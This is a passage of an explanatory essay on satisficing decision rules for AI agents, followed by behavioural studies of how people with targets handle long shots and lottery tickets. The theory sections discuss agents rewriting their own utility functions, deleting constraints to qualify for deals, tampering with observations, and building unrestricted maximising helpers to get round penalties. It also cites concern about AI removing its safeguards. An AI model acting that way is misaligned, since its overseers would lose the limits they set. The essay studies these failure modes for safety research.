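Whether an agent keeps its target depends on which utility function it uses to judge the change. An agent with a target of 9 that considers moving to 100,000 can value the resulting gamble by its current function, which gives 0.009, or by the function it would have afterwards, which gives 100. The earlier result, that a capped-payoff agent raises its target if it chooses the target by its own score, relies on the second. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows that an agent won't change its utility function if it foresees the effects of changing itself and judges the future by its current function. An agent that tries to get the most utility at each moment, by whatever function it has at the time,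 has an incentive to change it. An agent that doesn't know it can modify itself may do so by accident.

The result covers only the utility function. An agent might still tamper with the observations the function depends on, such as a count of its paperclips.

One of Armstrong's critics thought the satisficer in his argument was really a maximiser, because it valued every extra paperclip and merely had a loose rule about when to stop. The critic argued that if the wish to stop isn't part of the utility function, the agent will treat the rule as an imposition and ignore it when it can. The critic compared Armstrong's satisficer to a model of an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and can suspend the law whenever he likes.

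Armstrong replied that a satisficer is, by definition, content with one outcome even though it might prefer a better one. Such an agent tends to become a maximiser, and an agent whose utility function includes the contentment is already a maximiser. He therefore saw only a disagreement about words, and the critic accepted this. The distinction matters a great deal for long shots, though, because capping the payoff makes the agent keep a sure 9 rather than gamble.

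A capped-payoff agent could still lose its target through indifference. If it expects to meet only sure payoffs, a successor that maximises plain payoff would score just as well, so the agent has no reason to prevent the change. If a long shot then turns up, the successor takes it. Even a tiny chance of meeting a long shot would give the agent a reason to keep its target, as long as keeping it has no downside.

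The agent might also keep its own target but build something that has none. Several commenters worried that a satisficer would build a maximising helper, which could keep maximising after the satisficer's target was met. Suppose a capped-payoff agent has a 95% chance of reaching 9 by itself and a 99% chance with such a helper, and gets nothing if it fails. The helper raises the agent's expected payoff from 8.55 to 8.91, so the agent builds it. The agent's payoff is the same whatever the helper does with any surplus, including staking it on long shots. Another commenter thought a satisficer might prefer to make modest requests, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. The agent's choice depends on which approach is more likely to reach the target.

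### When would an agent leave its own rule alone?

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which agents preserve their own properties. Its main concern is that a capable AI might remove its safeguards. In the paper, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. The agents it studies follow versions of updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

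In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation, to maximise expected utility. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Every policy that involves self-modification therefore has the same expected utility as another that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

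The same reasoning works for a satisficer that scores whole policies, because policies that produce the same behaviour in a fair environment get the same score. If Sally picks her whole policy before the toss, she has no reason to rewrite herself. But she will still choose to gamble if the long shot is the only way to bring her expected payoff up to 9.

Fairness can also fail, as when a lender deals only with agents whose code contains no target. An agent that needs the loan may then delete its target to qualify.

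Realistic agents can't work out every response in advance, so Demski and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses one response at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button on two occasions. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on one occasion, it presses red on the other too. It would do better to turn itself into an agent that plans both presses together.

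To show that this second agent doesn't prefer to modify itself, Demski and colleagues need several more assumptions:

- The agent knows which decision rule it will use later.
- It doesn't expect coordination problems like the one with the buttons.
- Each modification changes only one response and can't force further modifications.
- The agent can tell how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose.

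They regard the limits on self-modification as severe and the last assumption as rather strong, comparing that assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They present the proofs as preliminary sketches. The proofs rule out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an agent that is indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same could still modify itself.

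### An agent that is never quite sure

A capped-payoff agent that keeps its target can still go to extremes to make sure it has reached it. Suppose its target is 10 paperclips and it has built 10, but with probability ε its memory or sensors are wrong and it has none. Its expected score is then 10(1 − ε). It could keep lowering ε by building more paperclips, installing cameras to count them, and adding robots to watch the cameras, but it could never get ε to zero.

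If the risk ε starts at one in a million and each round of checking halves it, the twentieth round lowers it by less than one in a trillion. This agent has no other use for spare resources, so it runs the twentieth round as readily as the first. It would refuse a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize of any size, but it will use everything it has to spare on much smaller gains in certainty. A best-chance agent does the same.

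The content-on-average and minimum-chance rules don't create this pressure. An agent that wants an expected 9 paperclips can stop when it is 90% sure of ten, and a minimum-chance agent can stop at 95%. One could also penalize the capped-payoff agent for using resources, so that it stops when the penalty for another check exceeds the gain. But the agent might then use a few resources to build a helper that has no such penalty.

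An "anti-Pascaline satisficer" rounds ε down to zero. It discards rare extremes, as in Armstrong's *Anti-Pascaline agent*, but only among the worst outcomes, because the cap already limits the best ones. If the cut-off is 1%, an agent that is 99% sure of having its 10 paperclips scores 10, and so does one that is 99.9999% sure, so neither gains anything from another camera. The agent still refuses the long shot, which fails 99.9% of the time, because that chance of failure is far above the cut-off.

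This removes the agent's reason to keep checking without giving it a reason to stop. The agent is indifferent between resting and building another million paperclips, so its choice again depends on a tie-breaker.

Rounding also makes the satisficer ignore real differences in risk. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) objects that people who ignore improbable possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With a cut-off of 1%, the satisficer doesn't care whether its chance of ending up with nothing is 0.9% or one in a billion. Barrington also objects that such people choose differently depending on how someone describes the possibilities, but the satisficer mostly avoids this problem, as Armstrong's agent did in Pruss's game.

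The agent may also find a way around its own cut-off. A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* imagined it setting up a helper that acts like an insurance company, buying rewards too improbable for other helpers to count and paying roughly what they are worth. A similar scheme would work for risks. Suppose 1,000 helpers each have a 0.5% chance of failing at their task. With a cut-off of 1%, each rounds its own risk down to zero, but a company that insured them all would expect five failures and so have a reason to pay for more checking.

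### Aiming for a range

Armstrong's critic also suggested an agent that wants its expected number of paperclips to be above 8 and below 11. This agent strictly prefers not to become a maximiser, because a maximiser would push the expected number above 11. Armstrong studied the same kind of agent in *not all non maximisers become maximisers*. He called it a doubly bounded satisficer, which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower bound q and an upper bound r.

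In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives the one it picks. Picking at random averages 1/2, and always picking the larger number averages 2/3. If the agent wants an average slightly above 1/2, it can pick the larger number when both are above 1/2 and otherwise pick at random. Armstrong points out that no natural utility function leads to this policy. The policy's correct average is 25/48. He gives 19/48, which must be a slip, since it is less than random picking achieves.

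The agent can even have circular preferences. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, an agent has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action becomes unavailable at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. It can meet this target by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which gives an average of 5. Any consistent ranking would give an average outside the target range.

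Armstrong admitted in the comments that this design is highly unstable and will usually turn itself into something else very quickly, though it has no particular tendency to become a maximiser.

He also pointed out that the agent can mix an extreme policy with a deliberately inefficient one, which would make long shots acceptable again. Suppose it wants an expected payoff between 8.5 and 9.5. It rejects a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 because the expected payoff of 100 is too high. But if the prize is 9,000, the expected payoff is 9, and the long shot is as acceptable as a sure 9. The agent can also make the 100,000 gamble acceptable by usually declining it. If it takes the gamble with probability 9% and otherwise takes nothing, its expected payoff is 9, although it ends up with nothing 99,991 times in 100,000.

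### Carrying the target from step to step

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that aims for an expected total over a series of decisions, to avoid the extreme actions that can result from maximising a badly specified goal. The user gives the agent an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable expected totals. If only one quantity matters, the aspiration is a range or a single number.

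The agent needs a model of its environment that gives the probability of each outcome. For a single quantity, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still get from each situation. It then chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and updates its aspiration after seeing what happens. The updated aspirations average out to an acceptable total. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent fulfils its original aspiration in expectation if that aspiration was achievable and the model is correct.

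In Sally's game, for example, she can achieve any expected payoff from 8.5 to 9 before the toss. Suppose she aspires to 8.75, the middle of that range. If she wins the toss, the range becomes 9 to 10, so she aims for the new middle, 9.5, and takes the 9 or the 10 with equal probability. If she instead starts by aspiring to 9, the top of the range, her aspiration rises to 10 after a win and she turns down the 9. She doesn't have to rewrite herself in either case, because she already updates her target as the game goes on.

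An agent that matches an expectation may still take a long shot, but it does so less often as the prize grows, whereas a maximiser becomes keener to gamble. Suppose the agent aspires to 9 and can choose only between a sure 8 and the long shot at 100,000. It takes the long shot with probability 1/92, or about 1.1%. If the prize rises to 100 million, it gambles only about once in 100,000 times.

If a sure 9 is also available, both it and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 9,000 fulfil the aspiration, so the agent needs another criterion to choose between them. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring a low variance. The variance is 0 for the sure 9 and about 81,000 for the long shot, so an agent that minimises variance takes the 9.

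They also propose safety criteria, such as avoiding situations from which the agent could make its environment very unpredictable. But they advise against minimising these outright, since that would bring back the problems of optimisation. They prefer that the agent choose partly at random, with safer actions more likely. If only this weighting counts against a long shot, the agent could still take one occasionally.

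The user can avoid relying on these extra criteria, because an aspiration can also include the probability of an event. Suppose the aspiration requires at least a 95% chance of getting 9 or more, and an expected payoff of no more than 9.5. The sure 9 meets both conditions, while the long shot fails the first, however large its prize. The first condition alone would let the agent gamble in the remaining 5% of cases, as it did in the draw. If no payoffs are negative, adding the second condition limits its overall chance of winning 100,000 to about 1 in 105,000, and the limit is lower for larger prizes.

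## Do people who set themselves targets refuse rare large gains?

People who set themselves targets usually meet them, but experiments don't show that targets make people refuse a long shot however large the prize. To show that, an experimenter would have to keep raising the prize at fixed odds. The studies below instead examine how people set targets, whether they care about their overall chance of success, and what makes a rare prize attractive to them.

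### People who state their own targets

Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016), in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, studied 298 students at Luiss University in Rome who each faced 36 investment choices. Apart from a show-up fee, a student earned either €4 or €14, and the investments determined the chance of getting €14. Money in a safe bond raised that chance whatever the market did, while money in a risky asset raised it more in a boom but not at all in a slump.

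In one case, a student had 3 units to invest and the chance of a boom was 14%. Putting either about 0.05 units or 1 unit in the risky asset guaranteed the €14 in a boom, but the chance of getting it in a slump was 86% with the smaller investment and 58% with the larger one.

About half the students first had to state two aspirations, the chance of winning €14 that they wanted in a boom and the chance they wanted in a slump. If their investment offered at least the chance they had asked for, they received exactly that chance, and otherwise they got the €4. They therefore did best to ask for exactly what their investment offered. With an investment that offered 80%, for example, a student who asked for 60% had a 60% chance of the €14, and one who asked for 90% had no chance of it.

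The students met both aspirations in about 80% of their choices, but they almost never set them at the best level. Excluding three special cases in which the bond paid nothing, they made 4,380 choices. The boom aspiration exactly matched the investment's chance in 178 of these, and the slump aspiration in 2. An exact match was hard because the students had to judge the chances from the heights of bars on a screen. But the boom aspiration was more than 2.5 percentage points too low in 87% of the choices, and the boom aspirations that were too low fell short by about 30 points on average.

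Trouble reading the bars can't explain all of this caution. When an investment guaranteed the €14 in a boom, the bar was full and easy to read, yet students asked for only about 70% on average. Di Cagno and colleagues suggest that people give up some of their chance of winning to protect themselves against their own mistakes.

This is closest to the minimum-chance rule, with a target of €14 and a required chance that the students chose themselves. But the experimenters paid them for following it, so the 80% success rate shows only that people can use such a rule, and they might not do so unprompted. The experiment also provides little evidence about long shots, because no investment could pay out more than €14.

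Students who stated aspirations made worse investment choices than students who didn't. Compared with the best choice, they gave up an average of 14 to 15 percentage points of their chance of winning, before any further loss from poorly set aspirations, while students who stated none gave up 7 to 8 points. Students with aspirations also put more into the risky asset, often beyond the point where it could help even in a boom, which looks more like confusion than a taste for risk.

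People may also stop paying attention to a target they have chosen. In *Aspirations as reference points*, 172 people stated a personal aspiration level and then made six risky choices in a row. They mainly compared their position with that aspiration in the early choices and with their starting wealth in the later ones. In models of adaptive targets, the target usually moves with recent payoffs, whereas these people switched to a different standard. Someone who refused a gamble early because they had already reached their target might therefore judge the same gamble differently a few rounds later.

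### Does the overall chance of success matter?

If people follow the best-chance rule, they should care a great deal about whether an outcome counts as a win and very little about its size. Payne (2005), in *It is Whether You Win or Lose*, tested this with gambles such as one with equal chances of winning $100, winning $50, breaking even, losing $25 and losing $50. Payne asked 375 people which outcome they would rather improve.

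Suppose the improvement is $10. Adding it to any of the five outcomes raises the expected payoff by $2, so a maximiser of expected payoff is indifferent between them. Adding it to the $0 outcome raises the chance of a gain from 40% to 60%, while adding it to the $100 outcome leaves that chance unchanged, so an agent that wants the best chance of ending up ahead adds it to the $0 outcome. Whatever its target, a capped-payoff agent never strictly prefers adding the $10 to the $0 outcome over adding it to the $50 loss, because an extra $10 is worth at least as much to it at lower payoffs.

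Payne's respondents were most sensitive to changes that increased the overall chance of a gain or reduced the overall chance of a loss. In a second study with 151 people, respondents cared about reducing the chance of a loss even when this lowered the expected payoff. Both results support the best-chance rule with a target at or just above zero, at least as one influence on choice.

Venkatraman, Payne and Huettel (2014, *An overall probability of winning heuristic for complex risky decisions*) recorded choices and eye movements in three studies and found further evidence that people often choose the gamble with the highest overall chance of winning when the options have many outcomes and include both gains and losses. How often they did so varied with the person and the context, so this seems to be one strategy among several.

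Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, combined the chance of success with ordinary expected utility, much as Levy and Levy's model for investors does. With t for the target, one can write the score as

E[u(X)] + a × P(X > t) − b × P(X < t),

where a is a bonus for success and b a penalty for failure. This is the same as maximising expected utility with a function that jumps at the target. If such a jump exists, moving a payoff from slightly below the target to slightly above it should affect choices much more than an equally small change elsewhere.

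Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, looked for this jump at zero, where researchers often assume the aspiration level lies. Their two experiments used lotteries that differed in the number of outcomes and in whether the probabilities were round numbers. They found no support for an aspiration level at zero in either simple or complex lotteries. This counts against the idea that people resort to choosing by the chance of winning whenever a gamble gets complicated.

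The results may conflict less than they seem to, because the designs differ. Payne asked people which outcome of a gamble to improve, which may have drawn their attention to whether each outcome was a gain or a loss. Diecidue and colleagues used lotteries designed to reveal a sudden jump in utility. If utility rises steeply but smoothly around zero, improving an outcome near zero can be especially attractive even without a jump. Payne thought his results fitted the original version of prospect theory better than expected utility. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and treat small probabilities as larger than they are.

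Neither study asked people for their own targets. Someone who needs $40 for a train ticket may care a lot about reaching $40 but not about crossing zero. The 2015 experiments are therefore evidence against a shared target at zero, but they don't rule out personal targets elsewhere.

Whether someone takes a long shot can depend on exactly where the target is. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1. Someone who wants the best chance of ending up ahead buys it, because keeping the dollar gives no chance of that, while someone who wants the best chance of not ending up behind keeps the dollar. Payne's respondents were sensitive to both chances, so the results don't show which would matter more in deciding whether to buy a lottery ticket.

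### Feeling poor and buying lottery tickets

A US state lottery ticket is a long shot that returns an average of 53 cents on the dollar, according to *Subjective Relative Income and Lottery Ticket Purchases* (Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein, 2008). Households with incomes below $10,000 nevertheless spend about 3% of their income on tickets. Haisley and colleagues suspected that people buy tickets partly because they feel poor compared with others, and tested this in two experiments at a Greyhound bus station in Pittsburgh.

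In the first experiment, 79 travellers earned $5 by filling in a survey about the city. They then reported their income on one of two scales. One scale had a top bracket of "more than $60,000", which put many of them near the middle. The other ran from "less than $100,000" to more than $1 million, which put nearly everyone at the bottom. The experimenters then paid each traveller in $1 bills and offered to sell them up to five scratch-off tickets at $1 each.

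The second experiment used 83 travellers and a different prompt. Half of the travellers answered questions about whether rich, middle-class or poor people were more likely to get a promotion, win at a slot machine, become mayor and so on. Haisley and colleagues wanted the questions to remind these travellers that a lottery gives everyone the same odds.

| Experiment | Tickets bought without the prompt | Tickets bought with the prompt |
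|---|---|---|
| Income scale that makes people feel poor | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Questions about advantages of rich and poor | 0.54 | 1.31 |

The second difference was statistically significant. The first was marginal (p < 0.09), but became significant at the 5% level when the analysis accounted for who regularly played the lottery. Each group had about 40 people, so the size of both effects is uncertain.

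The first experiment fits the best-chance rule if feeling poor raises a person's target. An agent that thinks $5 is enough has no reason to gamble it, but one that wants to escape poverty can't do so by keeping $5. The capped-payoff rule can't explain the purchases. If a $1 ticket returns 53 cents on average, buying it lowers the expected payoff by 47 cents, and a cap can only reduce the gain from winning. A capped-payoff agent therefore never strictly prefers the ticket, however high its target.

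But people didn't follow the best-chance rule very closely. Under that rule, an agent with a target far beyond $5 and no better way to reach it should spend all $5 on tickets, because each one adds to its chance. The travellers who felt poor bought 1.28 tickets on average. No one asked them about their targets, so the experiment shows that an income scale can change ticket buying, but not that it does so by raising a target.

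Haisley and colleagues mention two other explanations for the effect of feeling poor. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage suggested in 1948 that people with low incomes value a gain especially highly if it would lift them into a higher class. Research on prospect theory found that people tend to seek risk when their wealth is below a reference point. Under both explanations, a big win is more attractive to someone who feels poor, but neither includes the claim that only the chance of reaching a target matters.

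The second experiment suggests another explanation, which is that people may like a gamble that treats them fairly, whatever their target. The questions about advantages didn't put the travellers at the bottom of an income scale, yet ticket purchases more than doubled. But questions about rich and poor may also have reminded the travellers of their own low income, in which case both experiments may work in the same way.

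A simpler reason to buy a ticket is that people overweight small probabilities. Suppose payoffs are capped at a target of 1,000, and someone treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 as if it were one in a hundred. The long shot is then worth 10 to them instead of 1, so they take it over a sure 9. Someone with the same target who didn't overweight the chance would refuse. But overweighting doesn't explain why one group at the bus station bought more tickets than the other, unless the prompts also changed how people weighed the odds.

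People may also enjoy imagining a win. In another paper, Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein point out that a single ticket may seem worth its price to someone who fails to add up the cost of playing for years. The travellers at the bus station had also just received the money. The experimenters made them earn it so that it would feel less like a windfall, but acknowledge that this may not have worked completely.

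The size of the jackpot could help separate these explanations. Someone who follows the best-chance rule and needs $1 million doesn't care whether the jackpot is $10 million or $100 million, while someone who overweights small chances and has no cap on their payoff prefers the larger one. Ticket sales rise with the jackpot, which is hard to reconcile with a modest fixed target. But buyers may have different targets, and a huge jackpot may encourage people to raise theirs.

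### When people discover the odds for themselves

In many everyday decisions, people don't know the odds, only what has happened so far, and they may pass up a rare gain because they have never seen it. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared such decisions with ones where the odds are known, using 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read a description of each option's payoffs and odds. The other half could click two unlabelled buttons as often as they liked, seeing one randomly drawn payoff each time, before choosing which option to play for real money.

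There were six problems, and each student worked on three of them, so 25 people in each group faced each problem. These are the percentages who chose the first option:

| First option | Second option | Read the odds | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | Sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of 32 | Sure 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |
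| 10% chance of losing 32 | Sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |

The students who sampled chose as if rare outcomes mattered less. They were less interested in the small chances of 32 and more willing to risk a rare loss of 32. The difference between the groups was statistically significant in every problem except the second.

Small samples explain much of this. The students typically clicked only 15 times, about seven per option. In the choice between a 10% chance of 32 and a sure 3, 18 of the 25 who sampled never saw the 32. Only one of the 19 who saw it less than 10% of the time chose the gamble, compared with four of the six who saw it at least that often.

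The effect would be far stronger for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000. Seven draws miss the prize 99.3% of the time, so nearly everyone would see seven zeros and take a sure 9. Raising the prize to 100 billion wouldn't change this, because people can't respond to a prize they haven't seen. An observer might think these people had a modest target and were refusing the long shot. The few who saw a win would overvalue the long shot, because their seven draws would average more than 14,000 when its true average is only 100.

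In the problems with gains, this behaviour is hard to tell from the capped-payoff rule. An agent with a target of 10 would make the same choice as most of the sampling group in three of the four gain problems. The problems with losses are more informative, because this agent would accept a sure loss of 3 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 32, whereas 72% of the students who sampled took the risk. A target also can't explain why the group that read the odds chose so differently from the sampling group when the payoffs were the same, unless people set different targets when they have to sample.

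The best-chance rule fits less well. Taking an 80% chance of 4 over a sure 3 requires a target above 3, but taking a sure 3 over a 10% chance of 32 requires a target of 3 or less. Large majorities of the sampling group made each of these choices, so no fixed target explains both results.

Researchers disagree about whether people who sample give rare outcomes too little weight. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports that Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error could explain the difference. On that view, people respond sensibly to what they have seen, but small samples usually contain too few rare events. Hertwig and colleagues found that reliance on recent results is a second possible cause. The later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. People who rely mostly on recent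 results can neglect a rare prize even after many draws, because they probably haven't seen it lately.

The two explanations make different predictions about when people refuse long shots. If people pass up a rare gain only because they haven't seen it, telling them the prize and the odds should be enough to change their minds. If they rely too heavily on recent results, they might still pass it up after seeing enough draws to estimate the odds correctly. In both cases, whether they refuse depends on how they learned about the prize, even if they have never set themselves a target. The prizes in this experiment were also small, with each point worth two cents and the rare gain of 32 points worth 64 cents.
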